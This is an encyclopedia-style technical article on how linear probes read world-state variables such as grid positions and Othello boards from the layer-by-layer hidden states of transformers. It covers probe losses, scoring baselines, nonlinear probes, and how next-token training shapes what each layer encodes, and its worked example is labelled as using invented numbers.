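# Linear Probes for World State Across the Layers of Language Models Trained on Different Objectives

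## Hidden states, layers and world-state variables

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to test whether they reveal a chosen variable. The network stays frozen. In work on language models, the variable is often a fact about the situation that the text describes or implies, such as where a character is standing or the colour of a disc on a game board. Fitting a separate probe at every layer shows how deep in the network such a fact becomes readable. Comparing models trained with different objectives (the losses that training minimises) shows whether the objective changes that depth. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the standard architecture for large language models.

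### From tokens to next-token probabilities

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a model of a game, moves. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector called an embedding, and the transformer adds to it a second vector that marks the token's position in the sequence. The sum then passes through a stack of layers, usually from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each layer outputs one vector per token position, so an eight-layer model given fifty tokens produces four hundred vectors, all of the same length. Each of these vectors is a hidden state, which a probe takes as input.

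A layer has two working parts. The first is attention, which builds a weighted sum of vectors from the current position and earlier ones:

$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a linear transformation of the vector at position $j$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one and are largest where a "query" vector computed at position $i$ matches a "key" vector computed at position $j$. Positions after $i$ get a weight of zero, because a model that could see the next token would not have to predict it. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The second part, a small feedforward network (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

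Each part adds its output to the vector it works on instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, and what it writes there stays unless a later layer cancels it.

A matrix $U$ turns the last hidden state $h^L_i$ into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $y=\mathrm{softmax}(h^L_i U)$. The standard training objective, next-token prediction, trains the model to give high probability to the token that actually followed, and makes no reference to the world that the text describes. Jurafsky and Martin write that, as a rule of thumb, the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones.

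### A walker on a grid

One example is a walker moving through a grid of squares with walls between some of them. Each token in the record of its walk gives either the walls around the current square or the direction of the next step, never the coordinates. The walker's position is a world-state variable, meaning a fact about the process that generates the tokens, with a known true value at each step. It has to be inferred from the history, because no single token contains it. A report of a wall to the north might fit thirty squares, but after a step east, an open square, a step south and a narrow corridor, perhaps only one possible position remains.

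Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, built something very close to this. Their room had 15 × 20 squares but only four distinct observations, and one 4 × 4 patch occurred twice. A transformer trained on 400-step random walks predicted the next observation almost perfectly. The Rubik's Cube models of Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, have the same structure without the ambiguity. Their input gives the scrambled cube and then the moves, which together determine every intermediate state, but it never includes those states.

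If the history is consistent with several squares, no probe can reliably identify the right one. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) shows this in an agent that learned to navigate mazes. A linear classifier on the agent's recurrent memory gave uncertain predictions of its location at the start of an episode, nearly perfect ones after more observations, and uncertain ones again each time the agent restarted from a new place. Probe errors early in a walk may therefore reflect uncertainty that the observations justify.

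*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) is the closest published match to the walker. Its walkers start from a known origin and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps, and the only tokens are their moves. In small transformers trained on these walks, the first attention layer computes the position by averaging the moves. The head attends almost evenly to all the moves so far, so $\alpha_{ij}\approx 1/t$ after $t$ steps. The vectors it adds up point in opposite directions for left and right, and likewise for up and down, so their average is the walker's displacement divided by $t$. A linear probe recovers it right after that first attention step, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 to 0.99 on positions and times held out from the fit. This works because displacement is a sum of moves. A walker that must first use the walls to work out where it started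 has a harder problem, because a plain average of its tokens doesn't give its position.

### Current and upcoming state

The current state is the position determined by the tokens so far. An upcoming state is the position one or more steps later, and a probe for it can measure two different things.

If the walker is in a dead end and the rules forbid standing still, only one step is possible, so the input already determines the next position. The input also determines it if the text gives a route at the start and the walker then follows it. A probe that reads the next position in these cases has found the result of a computation on the input, made before the walker takes the step.

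At a junction the next position depends on a token that does not exist yet. With $s_t$ for the position after $t$ steps, $m_{t+1}$ for the next move and $F$ for the rule that says where each move leads,

$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,\,m_{t+1})$$

Once the current position is known, the next position and the next move carry the same information, so decoding the next position amounts to decoding the model's likely next move. That information must be present near the output in any competent model, because the last hidden state must yield the move probabilities. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* makes the same point about its own final-layer probes, which succeed in reading the next-step distribution "almost by construction". If the walks in the data turn left or right with equal probability, a probe for the next square will be right at most half the time, however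 good the model is.

Studies also differ in when they count the world state as having changed. After the token for "step east", the square to the east is the current state if the move takes effect at once, but an upcoming state if the position changes only with the wall report that follows. The hidden state is the same under either label, so readers can easily mistake a difference in labeling for a difference in how well models predict future states.

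### Belief states

For predicting what comes next, the position can be too much information or too little. The exact requirement has a name, the belief state: a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. In the notation of Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a summary $b_t$ of the tokens $X_{1:t}$ is a belief state if

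$$P(X_{t+1:T}\mid b_t)=P(X_{t+1:T}\mid X_{1:t})$$

where $X_{t+1:T}$ stands for all the tokens still to come. For a walker lost on a known map, the list of probabilities that it is on each square is a belief state. Once one square has all the probability, the list shrinks to a position. For a walker with an appointment to keep after 20 steps, position is not enough, and the summary must include the time.

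Predicting only the next token requires less information about the state. In one version of the 2026 grid, three squares have obstacles on both sides, so the walker can only go up or down from each, with the same probabilities at all three. One of the three is the endpoint, and the longer sequences of moves that can follow differ between the squares. A model could use the same hidden state for all three and predict the next move equally well, yet the trained transformers represented them separately.

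That result may not hold in general. Teoh and colleagues point out that next-token training does not guarantee a belief state in the last hidden state, because attention can go back to the earlier tokens at every later step, so the model need not compress the whole past into one vector. A recurrent network must do so because it carries its past forward in a fixed-size memory. So when a probe finds no position in a transformer's hidden state at one token, it shows only that the vector lacks that information in the form tested, and the network may still hold it elsewhere or in another form.

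### The Othello board

This kind of probing became well known through work on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. A square can change colour many times, often because of a move played far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of the squares played, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorization does not explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made errors only 0.02 percent of the time.

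Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4 percent at the best layer, not far below the figure of about 27 percent on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent, but its error stayed above 25 percent on the untrained network. This suggested that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

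In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but changed the labels to show whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The percentages of squares classified correctly at each layer were as follows.

| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
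|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Always guessing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game scores 61.8 percent. A direction in the hidden state that stands for "mine" would explain why the older linear probe failed. That direction would mean black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to give it a positive weight half the time and a negative weight the other half. A nonlinear probe can convert ownership to colour by combining it with whose turn it is.

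Linear probes became the usual test largely because a more powerful probe may do part of the computation that the researcher wants to credit to the model, while a linear probe can do little computation of its own. Linear readout also fits the architecture, because the layers read the residual stream through linear projections. Nanda and colleagues also showed that adding the directions they found to the model's hidden states changed its moves to suit the altered board.

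*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), however, reports a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes of a language-model agent moving about a grid. On 11 × 11 grids, linear probes identified the contents of cells with 39.1 percent accuracy, against 75.7 percent for nonlinear ones. Better labels may close that gap, as they did for Othello, or the agent may encode the map nonlinearly. The two accuracies alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

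### What counts as a world model

Li and colleagues used "world model" to mean an understandable model of the process that produces the training sequences. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, the term usually covers both the state of the environment and how each action changes it, so that the system can plan. Gupta and colleagues describe a world model of the cube in similar terms, but they measure its quality by probe accuracy on the state.

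Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to settle the usage with a definition built on probing. A network contains a world model if

$$\varphi = g\circ f_1\circ\alpha$$

For the walker, $\alpha$ writes the walk out as tokens, $f_1$ is the network up to some layer, $g$ is a simple map such as a linear probe, and $\varphi$ takes the position straight from the true grid. Both routes must give the same answer, at least approximately. Trivial cases also satisfy this requirement, so the definition adds conditions. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple map gets the position from the raw input, and "emergent" only if none gets it from the output. It is "causal" if it helps determine what the network does. For example, whether an Othello square is occupied is already a linear function of the list of moves, so decoding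 occupancy would not count as learned. It is doubtful that a walker's next position at a junction counts as emergent, because it is so close to the output.

The definition covers states but not dynamics, and it concerns the inside of a network, regardless of its behaviour. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing a model of the game in this sense. Dedieu and colleagues use a different criterion. They deny that an ordinary transformer learns an explicit world model, despite its near-perfect predictions, because the only way to find a route with it is to roll out possible walks, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the distance.

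Researchers disagree about what decoding proves, even on the narrower question of states. Much of the evidence from large language models comes from probes that recover real-world facts such as places and dates. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) compared such probes with a predictor given only each item's group, and this crude baseline captured nearly all of the variance ($R^2$ of 0.96 to 1.00). The language-model probes did better, but their gain within groups was modest. The paper concludes only that accurate decoding does not distinguish a world model from associations in the text, not that the models lack one. *Beyond World Models* (2025), which notes that "world model" has no universally accepted definition, raises the separate concern that a system might track states and transitions explicitly and still fall short of what people mean by understanding.

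## Fitting a linear probe at every layer

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes the method for image classifiers. For a language model, the researcher freezes the trained model, runs it on sequences whose true state is known, stores the hidden states from every layer, and fits one probe to each layer. Each probe's errors update only that probe. If they also updated the model, they would train it to expose the state, and the probe's score would no longer measure what the original training objective had produced.

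### Hidden states, labels and the data split

A model with eight layers gives nine vectors per token position: the embedding and the output of each layer. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) number them from 0 (the embedding) to 8 in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. Gupta and colleagues write the last hidden state of an $L$-layer model as $h^{L-1}$, so their layer 5 is number 6 in Brodjian, Hobley and Perona's numbering.

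The next choice is which token position to probe. In a list of game moves, every token completes a move, so every position has a state to decode. But in ordinary text such as "The cup is above the table", the hidden state at "cup" cannot contain the relation, because the model can't attend to later tokens. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave sentences like this to a version of Llama 3.2, an open language model, and took the hidden state at the last token before the full stop. At an earlier token, a probe could have failed just because the sentence was unfinished.

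Each stored hidden state then needs a label. For games and simulated worlds, the researcher replays the moves according to the rules and records the true state after each one. The labeled examples should not be split at random into training and test sets. Neighbouring steps of a walk share almost all their history and often have the same label, so a random split would put near-copies of the test examples into the training set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, therefore split their data by whole episode (one complete run from start to finish), with 80 percent of episodes for training and 20 percent for testing.

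Even when the data is split by episode, the same state can appear in both the training and test sets, since two walks can cross the same square. Gupta and colleagues guarded against this in their data for the smaller Rubik's Cube. They took scrambles eleven moves from the solution, followed the shortest solutions, and reserved every state along the way for testing. No training solution passed through those states, except a few within one move of the solved cube.

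### The probe and its loss

For a variable with a fixed set of values, such as the colour of a square, the probe at layer $\ell$ gives each value $c$ a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p^\ell(c\mid h_t^\ell)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\ell\cdot h_t^\ell+b_c^\ell)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\ell\cdot h_t^\ell+b_{c'}^\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^\ell$ is the hidden state at token position $t$, $w_c^\ell$ is a weight vector of the same length, and $b_c^\ell$ is a constant. Training chooses the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the true state $s_n$ over the $N$ training examples:

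$$\mathcal{L}^\ell=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p^\ell(s_n\mid h_n^\ell)$$

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. That makes scores from different layers easier to compare.

A board needs one such probe per square. Gupta and colleagues also fitted a separate probe for each time step, while Brodjian and colleagues used the same probes for all time steps. Fitting a single time step is easier. In Othello, for example, a linear probe for colour does badly across a whole game but could work if fitted only to move 20, because "mine" nearly always means the same colour at that move. A high score from step-by-step probes is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses one format throughout.

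For a continuous variable, such as a coordinate, the usual probe is a ridge regression:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert s_n-Wh_n^\ell-b\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the regression to fit noise using the hidden state's hundreds of coordinates. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary least squares, which Tehenan and colleagues used. Zhang (2026) set $\lambda=1$ in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. The same $\lambda$ can be mild at one layer and severe at another if the hidden states differ in scale, so it is safer to rescale every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance first, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did.

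### Scores

Accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, is easy to understand but can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The label for each square was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or NEVER if it would not. On most boards, most squares never have a box on them, so a probe that always predicts NEVER would have high accuracy.

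Suppose that 90 percent of the labels are NEVER (an invented figure). The lazy probe then has 90 percent accuracy. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead, which exposes it. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's uses of that label that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the macro version averages $F_1$ over the labels, giving each the same weight. The lazy probe gets 0.95 for NEVER and zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is 0.19.

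A simpler precaution is to print the majority-class score, the accuracy of always giving the commonest label, next to the probe's own. Brodjian and colleagues build this comparison into the score:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{error of the trivial guess}}$$

For the Othello board, their trivial guess was the most common value of each square. Their linear probe reached a skill of 0.975, meaning that it made 97.5 percent fewer errors than this guess.

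Using squared errors in the same formula, with the average value as the trivial guess, gives $R^2$, the standard score for continuous variables. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On held-out data, $R^2$ can be negative. Zhang found an $R^2$ of −1.31 for a linear probe that predicted the horizontal position of the ball in the Atari game Breakout from raw pixels. The probe had fit patterns in the training frames that made its predictions on new frames worse than guessing the average.

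The cross-entropy can also serve as a score, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A probe that spreads its probability evenly over the six colours of a Rubik's Cube square has a loss of $\ln 6\approx1.79$ nats, and a perfect one has zero. Unlike accuracy, the loss depends on confidence. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the true colour both count as correct answers, but the loss is 0.67 nats for the first and 0.01 for the second. Teoh and colleagues report losses as differences from a model trained on next-token prediction alone. A difference of 0.1 nats means the probe with the lower loss gives the true answer about 10 percent more probability, on a geometric average.

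### From the current state to an upcoming one

To probe for past or future states, the researcher keeps the same hidden states and changes the labels. For each offset $k$, the researcher fits a new probe to predict $s_{t+k}$ from $h_t^\ell$. The probe decodes the current state when $k=0$, a future state when $k$ is positive, and a past state when $k$ is negative. For positive $k$, the researcher drops the last $k$ steps of each episode because they have no label.

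Teoh and colleagues fitted 20 linear probes to models trained on short synthetic stories, one for each offset from 1 to 20. Stories have no simulator to supply a true state, so the probes' targets were the tokens themselves. The Sokoban labels have no fixed offset because the next push off a square may come after two moves or thirty, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after watching the whole episode.

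States that change slowly inflate these scores. If a walker stays in the same room on most steps, a probe that has learned only the current room will usually predict the next room correctly. The probe therefore has to beat a rule that assumes no change, which forecasters call persistence. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use persistence as the naive baseline in testing how well agents' internal models predict several steps ahead.

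### A worked example

This example, in which all the numbers are invented, uses a six-layer transformer trained on a walker's moves and wall reports in a four-room building. The walker spends 40 percent of its time in the largest room and changes rooms on 15 percent of its steps. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on held-out walks.

| Hidden state | Current room ($k=0$), % | Next room ($k=1$), % |
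|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 46 | 44 |
| Layer 1 | 58 | 55 |
| Layer 2 | 74 | 68 |
| Layer 3 | 89 | 79 |
| Layer 4 | 93 | 83 |
| Layer 5 | 92 | 86 |
| Layer 6 | 85 | 88 |
| Always the largest room | 40 | 40 |
| No change of room | – | 85 |

The embedding score is above 40 percent because some wall patterns are more common in some rooms, so even a single token carries some information about the room. The probe for the current room peaks at 93 percent at layer 4, so the transformer layers add 47 percentage points to the embedding score. In terms of skill, the embedding scores $1-54/60=0.10$ and layer 4 scores $1-7/60=0.88$.

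For the next room, the gain is nearly the same, at 44 points, and the best probe reaches 88 percent. That is only 3 points above the 85 percent from a rule that assumes the walker stays in the same room. This comparison slightly favors the rule, which uses the true current room, while the probe has to infer it. Even so, most of the 88 percent requires no information about where the walker is going.

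### What the embedding score leaves out

Zhang's results on IRIS, a system that learns to predict Atari games, show how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. In IRIS, one network turns each frame into tokens, and a transformer predicts the tokens that follow. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, the $R^2$ was 0.83 from the first network's output and 0.85 from the best transformer layer. The system as a whole improved greatly on the raw pixels, but the transformer layers added only 0.02. The position of the player's paddle was easy to predict at every stage, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 from the pixels alone.

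The embedding covers only one token, so the gain over it includes the benefit of gathering information from earlier tokens. Brodjian and colleagues used a stricter comparison, a linear probe on the whole sequence of inputs. For Othello, this probe reached a skill of 0.792 from the list of moves, compared with 0.975 for the probe on the trained model. They also trained a model on a version of the game without flipping, in which discs keep their colour and every game fills the same checkerboard. Both probes scored 1.000 there, so the model's perfect score is not evidence of what it computed. Comparisons with untrained networks and control tasks address related problems.

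Subtracting a baseline can also hide something. Suppose a late layer has discarded what the token itself reveals and kept only what comes from context. Its score may then fall below the embedding's, although it contains information that the embedding lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the probe both vectors at once. If $B$ is the embedding and $[B;h]$ is the two vectors joined end to end, the two measures are

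$$\text{Perf}(h)-\text{Perf}(B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Perf}([B;h])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

where Perf is the probe's score. They tried both on parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its embeddings. The plain difference fell from 0.20 bits at the first layer to 0.16 at the second (a bit is about 0.69 nats), but the conditional measure fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the apparent loss was information that the word itself already supplied.

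### Summarising a probe curve

Three numbers describe most probe curves: the first useful layer, the peak, and the drop from the peak to the final layer. In the invented example, the probe for the current room peaks at layer 4 and drops 8 points by layer 6, while the probe for the next room peaks at layer 6 and has no drop.

The first useful layer can depend on the threshold for "useful". If the threshold is half of the gain from the embedding to the peak, the first useful layer is layer 2 for both the current room and the next one. At 90 percent of the gain, it is layer 3 for the current room and layer 5 for the next. Reporting a single layer without its threshold is therefore not very informative. The position of the peak is just as unreliable when the curve is flat. In IRIS, the $R^2$ for the ball ranged from 0.84 to 0.85 across all the transformer layers, so it matters little which layer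 scored highest.

Curves can also differ in shape between variables in the same model, as *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports for a transformer trained on Sudoku. Probes for the state of rows, columns and boxes were nearly perfect from layer 4 to the end. Probes for whether a digit was still possible in a given cell did as well in the middle layers but much worse at the last layer, layer 8.

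A single average hides such differences. Gupta and colleagues summarise each model by its mean probe accuracy over the last four layers and all time steps, which is reasonable for ranking many versions of the same model. For the invented curve for the current room, this average would be 89.75 percent, the same as for a model with that accuracy at all four layers. They also use models of 8 and 16 layers for their two cube sizes, so the last four layers are half of one model and a quarter of the other.

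Researchers usually compare models of different depth by dividing the layer number by the total, so that layer 3 of 6 corresponds to layer 24 of 48. This assumes that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, which may not be true. If finding the position takes four layers in succession, a six-layer model finishes at a relative depth of 0.67, while a 48-layer model could finish at 0.08. Plotting the curves against both layer number and relative depth shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale. Deeper models are often also wider, which gives the probe more inputs. The hidden states in Gupta and colleagues' larger model have 1,024 coordinates, compared with 512 in the smaller one. To isolate the effect of a training objective, it is best to compare models of the same depth and width.

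### When "the same layer" has no clear meaning

Even that is not enough if the objective adds parts to the network. Teoh and colleagues compared the following five kinds of model on the stories and had to choose which hidden state to probe in each.

| Model | Added parts | Hidden state used |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | None | Final layer |
| NextLat | A small network that predicts the next hidden state, needed only in training | Final layer |
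| Multi-token prediction (MTP) | A separate transformer head for each future token, on top of a shared trunk | End of the trunk |
| Joint multi-token prediction (JTP) | A module that combines the hidden state with the tokens that follow | Just before the module's attention |
| Belief State Transformer (BST) | A second transformer that reads from the end of the text backwards | Final layer of the forward transformer |

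In the next-token model, only the output matrix comes after the final hidden state, while in MTP the end of the trunk is followed by a head that the model uses to predict the next token. A linear probe on the trunk bypasses that head, so if it predicts the next token poorly, its placement may be part of the reason. Teoh and colleagues chose the trunk because it should contain the most information about later tokens. But when they measured how many dimensions the hidden states of their taxi-route models occupy, they used the output of MTP's next-token head.

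The cleanest way to compare layers is to count from the input to the point where the network branches, then plot a separate curve for each head. The shared layers then line up with those of an ordinary model, and the separate curves show what happens after the split.

### What a nonlinear probe adds

When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing or just encoded nonlinearly. If a small neural network fitted to the same hidden states succeeds on held-out data, the information is present, but if it fails, the information may still be there. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested both kinds of probe on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They passed its true state through a fixed, reversible nonlinear function, which preserved all the information. A linear probe did poorly on the result, while a nonlinear one reached an $R^2$ of 1. Zhang found a similar gap in DIAMOND, a network that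 generates Atari frames. At one of its later stages, the $R^2$ for the ball in Breakout was −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one.

Comparing linear and nonlinear probes can also help explain why a probe's accuracy rises with depth. In the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, each layer computes only from the one before, so information about the image cannot increase with depth. Linear probes on one of these classifiers, ResNet-50, still improved almost steadily, with error falling from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent near the output, because the layers put the same information into a format that a linear probe could use more easily. In a transformer, attention can also bring information to a token position from earlier positions. If a nonlinear probe already succeeds at layer 2 but a linear one succeeds only at layer 5, the layers in between have probably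 changed the format. If both begin to succeed at layer 5, the information may well have arrived there from earlier positions.

The nonlinear probe needs its own baseline because it can do some of the computation itself. Brodjian and colleagues trained a model to predict the view of two moving discs, with each view a row of 128 pixels. From the raw views, a linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities with an $R^2$ of 0.31, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.89. With the trained model, the linear probe reached 0.87 and the nonlinear probe 0.97. The model therefore mostly converted information already in the views into a form that a linear probe could decode. With standard Othello, the nonlinear probe had little advantage on the raw list of moves, with a skill of 0.81 compared with 0.79 for the linear probe.

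## Where next-token models hold past, current and upcoming information

A model trained on next-token prediction uses each hidden state to predict the next token and to supply the keys and values that attention reads at later positions. On the grid, the hidden state after "step east" must help predict the next wall report. It should also hold information that the model can use at later positions to compute where the walker is.

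The balance between these uses changes with depth. Attention in layer $\ell$ reads the hidden states that enter that layer, so later positions can read an earlier position's hidden states only up to layer $L-1$. The output of the last layer, $L$, goes only to the output matrix, so information about the past is useful there only if it affects the next-token probabilities. This alone might make a probe for the current state succeed in the middle of the network and do worse at the top.

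### How later errors train earlier positions

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how next-token training can reward a hidden state for information that its own prediction does not need. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction at position $j$, and suppose that every position $i$ had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights $\theta$. The gradient of the total loss is then

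$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ come from each position's own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ exist because attention at position $j$ reads hidden states from position $i$. If a different hidden state at $i$ would have reduced the error at $j$, gradient descent moves the weights toward producing that state, even if the change does not improve the prediction at $i$. Suppose the walker starts in an open field, where every wall report is the same, and reaches a maze at step 11. Its location does not help predict the first ten reports, but errors in the maze can still train the model to track location in the field.

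Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another way features can arise. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at position 20 also runs at position 5, whether or not it is useful there. For any hidden state, they divide the gradient into three parts. The direct part passes through that hidden state to the prediction at the same position, the pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions, and the shared part bypasses it but trains the same weights.

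The first test of this used sequences that begin with a run of random tokens and continue with tokens drawn from the most frequent ones in that run. During the random run, knowing which token has been most frequent so far doesn't help predict the next one, but linear probes could still read the most frequent token from ordinary two-layer transformers. Blocking both the pre-cached and the shared part made the readout much worse, and restoring either one improved it.

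### Preparing for later tokens or reusing what helps now

Wu and colleagues give two possible explanations for why a hidden state helps predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useful only later, because the terms with $j>i$ rewarded doing so. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones needed at later positions. The walker's location could easily be a breadcrumb, since it helps predict both the next wall report and the ones after it.

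Wu and colleagues separated the two with myopic training. Every position can still attend to earlier ones, but the gradient of each loss stops at earlier positions' hidden states, which removes the terms with $j>i$. A myopic model can use whatever earlier positions contain, but it can't learn to store anything there for later use. The myopia gap is the best myopic model's loss minus the best ordinary model's, and it measures how much pre-caching contributes. Positions still share weights, so some breadcrumbs may be computations that the model learned because they helped at other positions.

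Their first test was a task that a small transformer should not be able to solve without preparation. The input at each position $n$ is a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The model has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is used only in answers after position $n$. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up the previous ten in its second. If the first layer didn't compute the sines, the second would have to compute all ten at once.

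Linear probes on the ordinary models gave the same result as the first method. After layer 1, the hidden state contained only the sine for its own position, and after layer 2 it also contained the earlier ones. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear correlation. With $p=0.3$, the normalized loss was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic one, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Even with $p=0.01$, when about 90 percent of the sines are never used, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic one 1.10.

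On natural text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch, with these results:

| Model | Loss, nats per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, with past hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the loss by 2.05 nats in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94 percent of the benefit did not require pre-caching. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a sequence, when there was little past to use, and fell behind later. The third model in the table only had to predict the next token, because the frozen ordinary model supplied its past. Its loss was just 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, so pre-caching made next-token prediction only slightly worse.

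Wu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size. Myopic training started from ordinary pretrained weights, so part of the growth may reflect how much the switch disrupted the models. The sequences in these language experiments were only 64 tokens long, which left few later tokens for preparation to help predict. The results therefore provide little evidence about pre-caching in today's much larger models, which might, for example, choose a rhyme well before the end of a line.

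Probing for a variable that helps predict the next token cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. A better test is to probe for a variable that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones. For example, transformers represented the three grid squares separately even though their next-move probabilities were identical. Pre-caching and weight sharing could both explain that result.

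Rofin and colleagues measured the two effects for Othello. Linear probes were less accurate on squares that don't affect which moves are legal next than on squares that do. They then repeated the training run with the same random seed and data order, and at each step measured how far each part of the gradient moved the hidden states towards their final values along the probe's directions. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals over training. A positive number means that part of the gradient helped form the representation.

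| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part had no clear effect, while the other two parts both helped. Of those two, the shared part probably had the larger effect, though the intervals overlap slightly. A probe may therefore find much of the board at a given move because the model uses the same weights at other moves, where those squares did matter. A single accuracy for the whole board combines squares that matter for the next move with squares that the model represents less reliably.

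### The past fades and the next token forms

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) gave the first detailed account of how these kinds of information change with depth. They trained six-layer transformers on the same text with different objectives. In the left-to-right language model, information about the current input token decreased from layer to layer, while information about the next token increased.

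They grouped the hidden states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between cluster and token (how much knowing one reveals about the other), rather than using linear probes. This method can detect nonlinear relations, but clusters mostly reflect the largest differences between hidden states. A token's identity could therefore disappear from the clusters and still be readable along a direction in which hidden states vary little.

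A second method gave the same result. Voita and colleagues took thousands of occurrences of common words and checked what those with the most similar hidden states had in common. Towards the top of the language model, they shared the preceding token less often and the following token more often. The model also first gathered information about how a word combines grammatically with the words to its left, then lost it as information about the words to its right appeared.

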